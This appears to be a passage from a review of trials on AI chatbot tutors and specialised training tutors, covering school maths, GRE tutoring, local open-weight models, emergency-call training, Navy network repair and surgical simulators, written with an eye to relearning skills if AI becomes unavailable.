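The best result from a long trial comes from Sierra Leone. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, covers 1,763 students in 48 maths classrooms. For about eight weeks, half the classrooms used Google's chatbot Gemini in half of their maths lessons, in a mode called Guided Learning that favours questions over solutions. The other classrooms were taught as usual. Teachers in both groups had received the same training, and an outside firm wrote and ran the tests.

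Scores rose by 0.26 SD in the classrooms with Gemini, which the report equates to 1.2 to 1.7 years of ordinary progress in low- and middle-income countries. The figure in years is large because, by this comparison, students there normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD a year, which left a lot of room to improve. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.49 SD. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their experiments, lists 1,423 students with both a first and a final test, so about a fifth of those enrolled lacked at least one of them. Google was testing its own product, although it had registered its analysis plan beforehand.

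Unlike Khanmigo, the chatbot in these lessons was hard to ignore. The teacher set the goal, wrote the opening questions, had students work with Gemini in pairs, and then led a discussion of what they had found. About 69% of students reached the 12 hours of use the researchers had asked for, and some classrooms more than doubled that. Only 5% of the conversations were mainly attempts to get answers. Google's team had expected far less use and credits the teachers as much as the software.

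Students who were already good at maths gained the most. The report suspects that motivation, reading and familiarity with computers held the others back.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM team and Eedi, a maths platform, describes an earlier trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When a student got a question wrong, the platform gave either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. In some of the chats, Google's model LearnLM drafted every message, and an expert human tutor could send the draft, change it or replace it.

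The tutors sent 76.4% of LearnLM's drafts unchanged or with one or two characters altered, often to remove an emoji. A later review of 3,617 drafts found five factual errors and nothing harmful. The tutors most often intervened to adjust the pace, because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had lost patience.

The most useful test was the first question on the next topic, which students answered before getting any help on it. Those who had chatted with LearnLM got it right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those who had chatted with a human tutor alone and 56.2% for those who had read a hint. The lead over human tutors could be due to chance, but the lead over hints almost certainly isn't. However, tutors supervised LearnLM, and their more substantial edits to a quarter of its messages may have kept some students from giving up.

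Tutors said the most useful feature of this arrangement was being able to help several students at once. A plant with three retired operators and sixty people to retrain might likewise have the operators check a chatbot's drafts instead of teaching one person at a time.

### Why the results differ

Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 SD across 14 other studies, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29 SD for the average. An average learner with that gain would do better than about 58% of learners without AI. But the trials differ too much for the average to predict the result of any one of them.

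| Trial | What the comparison group had | Time | When the test came | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Books and notes | Part of a 90-minute class | Same session | −0.2 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues, hints | Books and notes | Part of a 90-minute class | Same session | None |
| Contractor and Reyes | The web and a set text | 35 minutes, which most used in full | At once, then after a week | +0.28 SD, then +0.21 SD |
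| Shen and Tamkin | The same tasks without AI | As fast as possible | At once | −0.74 SD |
| Cruces and colleagues | The same task without AI | Participants' own choice | At once, on the same case | +0.17 SD (less educated), +0.07 SD (more educated) |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Remedial teaching, often with software | Scheduled sessions | End of term | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year |
| *Teaching with Gemini* | Normal lessons | Half of maths lessons | After eight weeks | +0.26 SD |

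The results differ partly because the trials compared the chatbots with different alternatives. Khanmigo was compared with small-group teaching and decent practice software, and Gemini with ordinary lessons in a country short of qualified teachers. The same effect appears within the British trial, where LearnLM's lead over written hints was nearly twice its lead over human tutors. An AI tutor would therefore be more useful to a workplace that has only written instructions than to one that can still call on people who know the job.

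Time also matters, because a chatbot lets learners stop early if they are free to leave once the work is done. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues in which AI users who spent as long on their homework as other students did equally well in exams, while the losses were mostly among those who finished fastest. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, an observational study described by FutureEd, is consistent with this. At Middlebury, both groups studied for about 33 minutes. Students with AI wrote less but read and searched more, so they spent the time they saved on the topic.

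Time can't be the whole explanation, though. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study learned much less with AI despite saving hardly any time, and the Turkish students did worse even though their classes were the same length. How people used their time seems to have mattered more.

Enforcement affects both the benefit and the harm of a chatbot tutor. Teachers in Sierra Leone made the chatbot part of the lesson, while in Tennessee it was optional and mostly went unused. In the Turkish classrooms, a teacher and a staff member were there to stop students from opening other programs. Without them, a student tired of GPT Tutor's hints could have gone to ordinary ChatGPT for the answer.

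The timing of the test explains less about these results than one might expect. Immediate tests can make a chatbot look more helpful than it is, as they did with the Middlebury students who had it write for them. But the two clearly harmful results also came from immediate tests, so the harm doesn't depend on forgetting. Unlike the microsurgery students, nobody in these trials took a test after a year away. Oreopoulos and Low could not tell whether the first year's gains had lasted through the summer.

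This account is based on comparing a handful of trials, and a broader comparison gives it little support. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference in results by length of study, type of learning task or choice of chatbot. Such comparisons can easily miss real differences because the studies vary in many other ways. The points about time and enforcement are reasonable guesses, but the evidence for holding back answers is firmer because it comes from experiments that varied how people used the same tool.

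### From school maths to a trade

The models in these trials included GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models have since overtaken all four. They are much like the older models that a partial withdrawal would leave running, so planners needn't assume that only the latest AI can teach. However, none of the four is open-weight, so a hospital could not have stored a copy to use during a general withdrawal.

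The subjects people learned in the trials are further from the proposal. They learned maths, facts about science and technology, and how to use a code library, and they showed what they had learned by answering questions or writing. The results are a reasonable guide to similar parts of a trade, such as knowing which tax rule applies or why the liquid in a tower is rising. The trials didn't test manual skills, such as stitching a wound or adjusting a valve. They also can't show whether someone who passes a quiz could do the job for a full shift.

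Schools also have written material to teach from, which a trade may lack. Turkish teachers gave GPT Tutor a worked solution for every problem. Eedi gave LearnLM an explanation of the misconception behind each wrong answer, and the teachers in Sierra Leone prepared each lesson themselves. The chatbot in the Turkish trial that had no such material was wrong about half the time. Newer models would do far better at school maths, but their training data may not include one plant's valve settings or one firm's accounting habits. Someone would have to write the exercises and check the solutions before the crisis, while there were still people with the skills to do it.

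It isn't clear whether lapsed experts would gain more from a tutor than these learners did. Contractor and Reyes mention a study of patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues, in which practice with an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. The stronger students in Sierra Leone also gained more. Someone who knows a field can ask better questions and is more likely to notice a wrong answer, so a lapsed expert might well gain more from a chatbot than a newcomer would. But in Argentina it was the less educated who kept a clear gain, and none of the people in these studies were relearning a skill they had lost.

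A worker whose ward or plant depends on their relearning a skill would probably try harder than a 13-year-old in a remedial class, but would also be under pressure to get the work done, as Shen and Tamkin's programmers were. If a partial withdrawal leaves workers with an older chatbot, many will ask it to do the job, and the work may go smoothly for months while nobody relearns anything. To avoid that, a manager would have to set aside hours when output doesn't count, have workers spend them with a tutor that holds back answers, and then test the workers without it.

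## Whether small or older models teach as well as the newest

To prepare for a general withdrawal, a hospital would need an open-weight model that fits on a machine it owns. Such a model will usually be weaker than the best hosted ones, and it will be old by the time a crisis comes. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a tutor's strength matters to the people it teaches. The company Handshake AI funded the trial, which ran for two months in the summer of 2026. Its 2,383 participants, mostly aged 18 to 24, worked on questions in the style of the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school.

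Each session began with a 27-question test in maths or verbal reasoning and about five minutes to review mistakes. Participants then spent an hour with a randomly assigned human or AI tutor or, in a third group, watched unrelated educational videos. Afterwards they took an unaided test with new questions. The human tutors taught by video call and had written GRE questions professionally or taught for the test for at least five years. The 13 AI tutors in each subject taught by typed chat. Each was a general model with fairly brief instructions to teach the method and not give away answers. It received the participant's first test with the correct answers, planned the hour, and wrote its own practice problems and answer keys.

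Even the participants who watched videos scored 7.8 percentage points higher the second time, perhaps because they had reviewed their mistakes and knew the format. Compared with the video group, participants with AI tutors improved by 6.15 points more, or one and a half to two extra correct answers, and those with human tutors improved by 7.04 points more. The AI tutors' effect was about 0.3 standard deviations of the starting scores, slightly more than the gain from Gemini in Sierra Leone.

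### Equivalent within a margin

Northcutt and colleagues conclude from an equivalence test that AI and human tutoring were equivalent. This kind of test assumes that the difference is too large to ignore, then checks whether the data rule that out. An ordinary significance test can't establish equivalence, because a study may be too small to detect a real difference. The researchers set a margin of 4.09 points, just over the value of one test question, and could claim equivalence only if the whole plausible range for the difference lay inside it. The AI tutors came out 0.58 points behind the human ones, with a 90% range from 2.18 points behind to 1.03 ahead, which is within the margin.

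The margin is generous, since a tutor could lose half the benefit of human tutoring and still pass in a large enough trial. The AI tutors as a group did better than the margin required. Even at the bottom of their range, they kept about two-thirds of the human tutors' benefit.

The AI tutors passed the test of equivalence with human tutors in maths but not in verbal reasoning, where they were 2.19 points behind and might have been as much as 4.31 behind. The evidence on human tutors is also thin, as there were only nine per subject, and 102 of the 140 human sessions belonged to a single cluster linked by shared tutors or students. One simpler analysis, which ignored starting scores, did not show equivalence in maths either. The combined result held in other checks, including one that dropped everybody who had taken both subjects.

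### Weak and strong tutors

The most useful result for the proposal concerns Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model with 31 billion parameters. It was one of six AI tutors that individually passed the equivalence test, and an hour with it cost about 7 cents in computing. Its participants finished 1.09 points behind those with human tutors, with a range from 3.93 points behind to 1.75 ahead. They may therefore have gained less than half the benefit that human tutors provided, but they more probably gained most of it.

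The table compares Gemma with some of the other tutors. The gains are in percentage points, adjusted for starting scores and combined across both subjects.

| Tutor | Type | Average gain | Plausible range | Typical reply time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, highest reasoning setting tested | Large, closed | 16.0 | 13.7 to 18.4 | 11 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Large, closed | 15.7 | 13.4 to 17.9 | 31 seconds |
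| Gemma 4 31B | Small, open-weight | 13.1 | 10.7 to 15.5 | 14 seconds |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Small, closed | 13.0 | 10.9 to 15.0 | 2 seconds |
| Claude Opus 5 | Large, closed | 12.6 | 9.8 to 15.4 | 15 seconds |
| Kimi K2.6 | Large, open-weight | 12.2 | 9.8 to 14.5 | 19 seconds |
| Human tutors | | 14.9 | 12.4 to 17.3 | |
| No tutoring | | 7.8 | 5.8 to 9.7 | |

A test found no differences among the 12 AI tutors used in both subjects. Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion parameters, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), yet people learned no more from it than from a model about a thirtieth of its size. GPT-5.5 Pro cost $21.24 a session, more than 300 times as much as Gemma. Experienced tutors who compared lesson plans without knowing which model wrote them tended to favour Anthropic's Opus models, but participants taught by Opus 5 ranked near the bottom.

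Strong models could still have a modest advantage. They had the three highest averages (Gemini 3.1 Pro came third), and with only about 160 sessions per tutor, the trial could easily have missed a gap of two or three points, a third to a half of what AI tutoring added. The trial does make it unlikely that a hospital relying on a stored copy of Gemma would lose most of the benefit of a better tutor.

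The results may have been similar because much of the learning came from practice, whichever model supplied it. Northcutt and colleagues had no group that spent the hour on practice problems alone, so they can't separate the effect of practice from that of the tutor. The Tennessee trial of Khanmigo left the same doubt. If practice explains the results, a stored bank of good problems might teach nearly as well as any of these models.

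Faster replies might also help weaker models keep up, though the links found in the maths sessions are too weak for speed to matter much. People who got faster replies sent more messages, those who sent more messages solved more practice problems correctly at the first try, and those who solved more problems improved more. Replies that took ten seconds longer were associated with about five fewer messages, that drop in messages with about a quarter of a problem fewer solved, and that drop in problems solved with about 0.15 points less improvement. The researchers found these links by trying many combinations of measures, and none was statistically significant in the verbal sessions. A slow local machine would probably annoy learners more than it would limit their progress.

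### How old a model can be

All the tutors in the trial were recent. Gemma 4 would count as older if the distrusted system were GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. But nobody has repeated the experiment with models from 2023 or 2024. Participants took the last test right after the tutoring, so the trial can't show whether people taught by weaker models forget sooner.

Small models have improved so quickly that a year's difference in age can matter more than size. Google DeepMind compares Gemma 4 31B with its predecessor, Gemma 3 27B, which is nearly as large. On a 2026 maths competition for American high school students, the newer model got 89% of the problems right and the older one 21%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, they scored 84% and 42%.

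Those figures don't directly show how well a model teaches. GRE maths goes no further than high school algebra, which every model in the trial handles well, and skill beyond what the lesson needs may add little. A tutor with less skill than the lesson needs starts to make mistakes. Participants disputed about 11% of the answers GPT-5.4 mini gave to its maths problems, compared with 2.4% across all the tutors. Some of those participants will have been wrong, but expert reviewers also tended to rate practice problems lower when they came from models whose answers were disputed more often. People taught by GPT-5.4 mini learned about as much as the rest, perhaps because they knew enough maths to notice when an answer looked wrong. A newcomer to a chemical plant would not know enough about it to notice a tutor's mistakes.

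### Reactors and accounting

Gemma does much worse on a trade that people seldom write about online. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) gave the same 31-billion-parameter model 14 past papers from an exam on which American reactor operators had to score at least 80%. The four-choice questions covered physics, heat and plant components. The researchers tested the model as downloaded, when given passages from the government handbooks that candidates study, and after further training on 3,577 other exam questions.

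| Version of Gemma 4 31B | Correct answers | Papers passed |
|---|---|---|
| As downloaded | 52% | 0 of 14 |
| With handbook passages | 62% to 65% | 0 of 14 |
| After further training | 76% | 4 of 14 |
| After further training, with handbook passages | 78% to 80% | 5 to 8 of 14 |

The first score is surprisingly low for a model that does so well on graduate science. Google DeepMind had the model reason at length before answering when it produced its figures, and different settings may explain part of the gap. Even so, a plant that downloaded Gemma and used it as is could have a tutor that gets half the basics wrong.

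Further training helped most, but the plant would have to arrange it in advance, because the explanations Gemma trained on came from a stronger hosted model, Gemini 3 Flash, and such a model might not be available after a general withdrawal. The training also left gaps that are hard to see. On one exam paper, the retrained model with handbook passages scored 68%, 11 points below its average for that type of reactor, although the original model's score on that paper was only slightly lower than usual. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the training questions missed some of the paper's topics. They warn that a model will not become less confident on topics its training barely covered, so somebody has to check the coverage topic by topic.

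The exam leaves out emergency procedures and everything specific to one plant. Operators needed a separate site exam and a practical test for those.

A tutor with the right documents can still explain them incorrectly. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (Shapiro and Lindemann, 2026) describes a tutor that the University of Lethbridge's business school runs on its own machines. It looks up passages from the course materials and gives them to Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from 2024 with about a quarter of Gemma's parameters. In a check of ten questions chosen to expose faults, the sources fully supported only three answers. Four times the tutor failed to find material that was there, two answers contradicted the sources, and one was partly right. Every citation led to a real passage, so a worker who checked only that the reference existed would have accepted the wrong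 answers too.

A larger model did not clearly solve the problem. Shapiro and Lindemann tried one with 35 billion parameters on 12 difficult cases, along with new instructions and automatic checks on its quotations. It did better on five and worse on three. In one error, it presented a qualified advantage of holding cash as a guarantee.

Two changes that didn't require a better model were more successful. The tutor had often failed to identify the topic when a student asked something like "Can you show me that with numbers?" New software that worked out what such questions referred to raised the share it got right from 23–52%, depending on the course, to at least 90%. The school also prepared 435 quiz questions with hints, answers and explanations. A stored quiz needs no AI when students use it, so it runs on almost any computer, and an expert can check every line beforehand. But the instructors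 had not yet reviewed these questions, and the study did not measure whether students learned.

### What a local tutor needs

Memory is the first requirement. Gemma's 31 billion parameters take up 62 gigabytes (GB) when stored at 16 bits each, or 15.5 GB when rounded to 4 bits. Google puts the requirements at 69.9 GB and 17.5 GB, which allows for other data. It also publishes 4-bit versions that it trained to compensate for the rounding, and says they perform almost identically to the 16-bit version. Northcutt and colleagues used a hosted copy of Gemma, so nobody has shown that a 4-bit copy teaches equally well.

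| Gemma 4 model | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Score on graduate science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31B | 69.9 GB | 17.5 GB | 84% |
| 26B | 57.7 GB | 14.4 GB | 82% |
| 12B | 26.7 GB | 6.7 GB | 79% |
| E2B, for phones | 11.4 GB | 2.9 GB | 43% |

The machine also has to keep each learner's conversation in memory. Google DeepMind lists 1.1 GB for a conversation of 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words. A graphics card with 32 GB could hold the 4-bit model and about ten long conversations. The 16-bit version needs a 96 GB card or a workstation with a lot of shared memory. Hwang and colleagues ran theirs on an Apple machine with 128 GB.

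Speed limits the number of learners more than memory does. The university uses two small desktop machines in the same class as NVIDIA's DGX Spark, each with 128 GB of memory. According to NVIDIA, the Spark can read 273 GB from memory per second. It must read the whole model to produce each token, so the 4-bit Gemma could not exceed about 15 tokens a second. At a more realistic 7 tokens a second, a 200-word reply would take about 40 seconds, and longer if the model reasoned first.

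Shapiro and Lindemann kept their 8-billion-parameter model partly for this reason. It took about 8.4 seconds per answer, while Gemma 3 12B took more than twice as long and exceeded their time limit. They did not measure how many students could use a machine at once, but *StudentBench* allows a rough estimate for Gemma 4 31B. The model sent each participant about 41 messages in the hour. At 40 seconds each, that would keep a machine busy for 27 minutes per learner. A machine can work on several replies together, because it reads the model once for all of them. If it handled four at a time, it could serve nine learners at most, and perhaps five without long queues. With five learners at a time, it could give 50 workers an hour each over a ten-hour day.

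Google supplies a small helper model that speeds up the main model by predicting the next few tokens, which the main model then checks all at once. In one test in Suzuki Shoten's *Gemma 4 MTP on GB10*, this cut a task from 91 seconds to 26 on the DGX Spark's chip. Gemma 4 26B is another faster option, because it uses only 3.8 billion parameters per token and scores almost as well as the 31B model, though Northcutt and colleagues did not include it.

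Shapiro and Lindemann did not measure electricity use either. If a compact machine draws 200 watts, a small generator could power it, and ten hours of teaching would use 2 kilowatt-hours, or about 40 watt-hours per learner, not counting screens.

A local copy of Gemma would keep running in a partial withdrawal, and in a general one if investigators allowed it. Hwang and colleagues' version needs no network once it is set up, and Gemma's licence lets anyone copy and modify the model. The university's tutor would need changes, because students reach it through a campus web gateway. In an infrastructure withdrawal, the desktop machine would work only as long as its generator had fuel. The phone version of Gemma would last longer on little power. Its science score is about the same as Gemma 3 27B's, but Northcutt and colleagues did not test a model that small as a tutor.

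## Specialised tutors in military, surgical and emergency training

Engineers have been building specialised tutors since about 1970. Researchers have tried using them to teach jobs such as repairing ships' computer networks and removing tumours, which are closer than school maths to the work people would have to take back from AI in a crisis. A typical specialised tutor has a model of the task, a running estimate of what the learner can do, and rules for choosing the next problem or hint. It usually can't do the job itself, so a tired learner can't hand the work over to it the way some programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study handed theirs to an AI assistant.

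### How a tutor chooses the next problem

Chen, Zhang and Ma (2026) developed PACE, a program for training people who answer emergency calls, with the 9-1-1 centre in Nashville, Tennessee. Trainees practise on simulated calls, and PACE recommends which calls each of them should take next.

Its model of the task is a map of 1,053 items covering 63 types of incident, including questions the call-taker must ask, instructions to give the caller, and the conditions that make each necessary. Links show which items depend on others. For example, whether a patient is conscious affects whether the caller should start CPR, so a trainee who is bad at finding this out will mishandle cardiac arrests, drownings and overdoses. When Chen and colleagues removed single skills from a set of 500 computer-generated calls, an average of 49% of the calls failed.

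For each item, PACE keeps one running total of evidence that the trainee has mastered it and another of evidence against:

estimated mastery = evidence for ÷ (evidence for + evidence against)

Suppose a trainee starts with 2 points of evidence for and 2 against knowing how to check consciousness, which gives an estimate of 50%. On the first call, the trainee asks unprompted whether the patient is conscious. If that earns a full point, the estimate rises to 3 out of 5, or 60%. On the second call, the trainee asks only after a prompt from the caller, which earns half a point and raises the estimate to 64%. On the third, the trainee assumes that a gasping patient must be awake. PACE treats this as a misconception and adds 1.5 points to the evidence against, so the estimate falls back to 50%. A slip would have added only half a point, leaving the estimate at 58%.

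PACE also lowers its estimates when a trainee goes without practice:

estimate after a break = estimate before ÷ (1 + κ × time away)^ψ

Here κ sets the time scale, and ψ is how quickly this trainee forgets. With illustrative values of 1 per week for κ and 0.3 for ψ, an estimate of 80% drops to 53% after three weeks and 35% after fifteen. The estimate falls quickly at first and then slowly, like Ebbinghaus's savings.

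Trainers could not tell from an estimate of 35% whether someone was a lapsed expert or a half-trained worker. PACE could distinguish the two only through a separate estimate of how much each trainee gains from practice.

To choose the next calls, PACE starts with 297 scenarios and drops those the trainee isn't ready for. It predicts a range for how much the trainee would gain from each remaining scenario, draws a random value from each range, and picks the scenario with the highest draw. As a result, it mostly picks scenarios with a good record but sometimes tries one whose value is still uncertain. It chooses five calls at a time this way, and a trainer makes the final decision. The trainee in the example would probably soon get another call in which consciousness matters, perhaps a drowning.

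So far, the evidence for PACE is mostly about saving trainers' time. A trainer usually has about 12 trainees, and reviewing all their practice calls would take more than 83 hours a day. Chen and colleagues estimate that PACE cuts the time per call from about 11.6 minutes to 34 seconds. Its choices matched the judgement of experienced training officers about 95% of the time.

The evidence on learning is weaker. Simulated trainees reached competence 19.5% sooner with PACE than with rival methods, but the researchers had set how fast these trainees learned and forgot. Real call-takers may not learn this way. PACE also observes each trainee for 15 sessions before it recommends anything, which would be a long wait in an emergency.

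### Recording the experts

The Digital Tutor has produced the most striking results of any specialised tutor. DARPA, the US military's research agency, built it with the Navy to train the technicians who look after ships' computer networks. *Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) gives the fullest account of it. Fletcher and Morrison worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a government-funded research centre that carried out four of the five assessments of the tutor as an outside evaluator.

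The developers first auditioned human experts in half-hour lessons and chose 24 who knew part of the subject very well and could teach it one to one. Apart from the first week, which the software could already handle, these tutors taught a 16-week course to 15 sailors, 12 of whom finished. The developers recorded every conversation. A content author, usually one of the tutors, went through the recordings and worked with an engineer to turn them into software. The team tested each part on learners and revised it until it taught well enough. Finding the tutors and running the human-taught course took about half the budget.

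Sailors using the finished tutor worked on the same software that ships use while it tracked their actions. One part of the tutor inferred how they were approaching a problem and what they had misunderstood. Another chose the next problem, and a third questioned them in writing and called an instructor when it needed help. The tutor rarely gave answers or direct hints. When sailors got stuck, it asked why something had or hadn't happened. It also asked them to explain both right and wrong answers.

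GPT Tutor held back answers in a similar way and did no better than a textbook, so holding back answers can't fully explain the Digital Tutor's success. The sailors also had far more time with their tutor and far more human support. They used it for about six hours a day, then spent two hours in a study hall where a Navy instructor worked with about five of them. An outside expert often joined the last study hall of the week for the hardest questions. The results below are for this whole arrangement, and nobody has tested the software without the human support.

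### Sixteen weeks against nine years

In spring 2012, the evaluators compared 12 graduates of the complete course with two other groups of 12. One had just finished 35 weeks of classroom and laboratory training. The other consisted of working technicians with an average of 9.6 years' experience, whom their commands had picked as especially capable.

Everyone took about four hours of written tests and an interview with senior technicians. Teams of three then spent two and a half days repairing faulty networks and half a day finding security problems. On the last day, teams of six built a network from parts.

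| Test | Digital Tutor (16 weeks) | Classroom (35 weeks) | Working technicians (9.6 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written test, out of about 350 | 272 | 164 | 132 |
| Faults repaired | 104 of 140 attempted | 33 of 87 attempted | 52 of 100 attempted |
| Harmful changes left behind, per fault attempted | 0.30 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Interview rating, 0 to 5 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Security exercise, share of points | 44% | 45% | 69% |

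On the written test, the tutor's graduates scored 3.1 standard deviations (SD) higher than the working technicians and 3.5 SD higher than the classroom graduates. For comparison, Fletcher and Morrison put the average effect of early computer drill programs at about 0.4 SD, and the best long trial of a chatbot tutor found an effect of 0.26 SD.

The effects for repairing faults are even larger, at 4.2 and 8.0 SD, but they should not be taken literally. They come from four teams per group, and scores within each group were similar, which inflates any gap between groups when it is measured in SDs. A more informative result is that the tutor's graduates repaired twice as many faults as the working technicians and left less damage behind. In network building, where each group had only two teams, the evaluation's summary and main text give different figures for the tutor's lead.

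Security was the exception, with graduates of the finished course doing no better than the classroom group. The security expert who was supposed to teach that part of the human-taught course was called away shortly after it began. The substitutes knew less and were less skilled tutors, so the developers never got good lessons to copy, and the finished course taught much of the subject by lecture. The approach seems to depend on having the right experts to record.

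### Objections to the Digital Tutor results

Twelve people per group is very few, but an earlier assessment tested sailors individually, with 20 in each group. Those who had spent seven weeks with the unfinished tutor averaged 26.6 points on repairing faults, compared with 5.7 for graduates of a 19-week classroom course. The difference was 1.9 SD, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The tutor's results also don't seem to be explained by it having better students. The classroom groups had slightly higher scores on the military's aptitude test. In the final assessment, the classroom group consisted of the first 12 people in a class of 30 to pass a certification exam, so they were probably among the stronger students in that class.

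The comparison with working technicians is less fair. The evaluators took the faults from about 20,000 requests for help that shipboard technicians had sent ashore because they could not solve the problems themselves, so the test will tend to make those technicians look bad. The written test also favoured people fresh from a broad course, since technicians on large ships often specialise, as Fletcher and Morrison acknowledge. The classroom graduates had neither disadvantage, so the comparison with them is better evidence for the tutor, though it doesn't show that 16 weeks of training can replace nine years of experience.

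A related objection is that the course closely matched the tests. This matters less in vocational training than in school, because a test that uses real faults on real equipment is close to the job. If a ward needs nurses to chart on paper, a tutor that taught exactly that would suit it well. A more serious concern is that the evaluators tested graduates at the end of the course and did not follow up to see how much they forgot.

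An 18-week version of the course for military veterans provides some evidence from outside the Navy. It taught 97 veterans, most of them unemployed and few with any experience in computing. None dropped out for academic reasons. Six months after graduating, all but one of those who had looked for work in the field had found it, at a median salary of $73,000, roughly what a network administrator with three to five years' experience earned. Employers had no reason to favour the tutor, so these results are good evidence that it did not just teach to the test. But Fletcher and Morrison mention no comparison group, and the employment figure leaves out veterans who did not look for such jobs.

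The Digital Tutor has not become common in training, and money may be part of the reason. Fletcher and Morrison call it expensive both to build and to use. They cite a 2010 estimate, co-written by Fletcher, that classroom training followed by seven years on the job would cost about 62% more per person than the tutor for the same level of skill. The estimate came two years before the evaluators tested the complete course, and it assumes that classroom graduates need those seven years to catch up. Even if the estimate is right, whoever builds a tutor pays up front, while the savings come later and often go to a different organisation.

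The tutor would also need to handle time differently for people relearning a job. It originally gave everyone about a week on each topic and set harder problems for those who finished early, which suited the Navy because it wanted experts and had a fixed 16 weeks. In an emergency, a manager would rather set a fixed standard and let people leave once they reach it. According to Fletcher and Morrison, programs that let learners move quickly through what they already know have cut training time and costs by as much as a third. Lapsed experts could save more because they start out knowing more than most learners.

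### Rare faults and Sherlock

Sherlock, a US Air Force tutor from the 1980s, taught technicians to find faults in a test stand, the equipment they used to check aircraft electronics. Fletcher and Morrison report that 20 to 25 hours with Sherlock improved performance on difficult and rare faults about as much as four years on the job.

That comparison concerns problems that a technician seldom meets at work, which helps explain why the result seems almost too good. Someone who sees a certain fault once a year gets four chances in four years to learn from it, while a simulator can present it four times in a morning. The difference would probably be much smaller for everyday faults, but rare faults matter a great deal in a crisis. Practising routine work would bring back routine skills fairly quickly, but the accountants who gave up their software were caught out by differences they had never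 needed to think about.

IMAT, a Navy trainer for sonar operators, ran on a laptop, so it could in principle keep working if networks failed. In a trial at sea, two days of training with it increased the area a submarine could search effectively by a factor of 10.5.

### Teaching hand movements

Researchers at McGill University in Montreal have run several trials with medical students on a brain surgery simulator to see whether an AI tutor can teach skilled movement. The students remove a virtual tumour with a suction tool in one hand and forceps in the other, and the controls push back as real tissue would.

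Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, divided 70 students into three groups. Each student made five practice attempts of up to five minutes, then performed a longer, more realistic operation. Between attempts, one group got feedback from an AI tutor that measured bleeding, the force and acceleration of the forceps, and the distance between the two tools. A senior surgical trainee taught the second group remotely, and the third group had no teaching.

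The laboratory scored the students with another of its programs, on a scale from −1 for a novice to 1 for an expert. By the end of practice, the AI group had reached 0.14, while the group with human teachers was at −0.62, no better than when it started. The AI group also scored much higher in the final operation. But experts who watched videos of that operation without knowing who had taught whom gave the AI group 4.6 out of 7 and the human-taught group 4.4, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The human teachers did not know what the AI tutor measured, so they may have been teaching things that the laboratory's program did not score.

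A second trial, *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2024), was fairer to the human teachers, who stood beside the students and could demonstrate on the simulator. A newer AI tutor spoke to its students during the operation whenever it detected an error that lasted at least a second. A third group only saw its scores after each attempt. The 97 students each attended one 90-minute session.

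By the last practice attempt, the AI group led the human-taught group by 0.33 on the laboratory's scale. The lead fell to 0.03 in the final operation, which everyone did without help. Chatbot users in some of the school trials also lost their advantage once they had to work alone. But the final operation was also harder, so the lead may have shrunk because the students had trouble applying their skills to a new task, rather than because they lost the AI's help.

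The experts again rated the two groups similarly, giving 4.3 to the AI group and 4.1 to the human-taught group, although the AI group did better at controlling bleeding. The two experts seldom gave the same score, so they could have missed a real difference.

The best arrangement may be to give the AI's measurements to a human teacher. Giglio (2025) reports that, in a trial with 87 students, those taught this way performed better than those taught by the AI tutor alone and carried more of their skill over to a new task. The British maths trial described earlier, in which human tutors checked an AI's drafts, also combined human tutors and AI successfully.

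### Habits nobody meant to teach

The first McGill tutor also changed aspects of students' performance that it was not meant to teach. *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* (Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the recordings to compare 23 students who had used the tutor with 23 who had received no teaching. It covered 180 performance measures and used 14 practising neurosurgeons as the standard.

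The tutor taught only four measures, but 52 others changed significantly in its students and not in the comparison group. With this many tests and no correction for their number, several of these changes were probably due to chance. Some were clearly good, such as the students doing less damage to healthy tissue and reaching the surgeons' standard on that measure. However, the hand holding the suction tool became slower, and they removed the tumour more slowly than students without any teaching. On both measures, they ended up further from the surgeons' performance.

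The tutor had told students to avoid sudden movements of the forceps and keep their tools close together. It had never told them to slow down, but moving slowly is one way to follow both instructions. Fazlollahi and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. They also point out that experts had rated the tutor's students higher than the untaught group for economy of movement, so the slowness may matter less than the measurements suggest. But a hospital using such a tutor would need experienced surgeons to watch for habits that the software doesn't measure.

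*Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (Hanna, Gad and colleagues, June 2026) is a meta-analysis of the three McGill trials and an older study from Taiwan, covering 268 people in total. Students with AI tutoring scored 0.20 points higher on the experts' seven-point scale, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 0.39 points. The researchers rate the certainty of this result as low.

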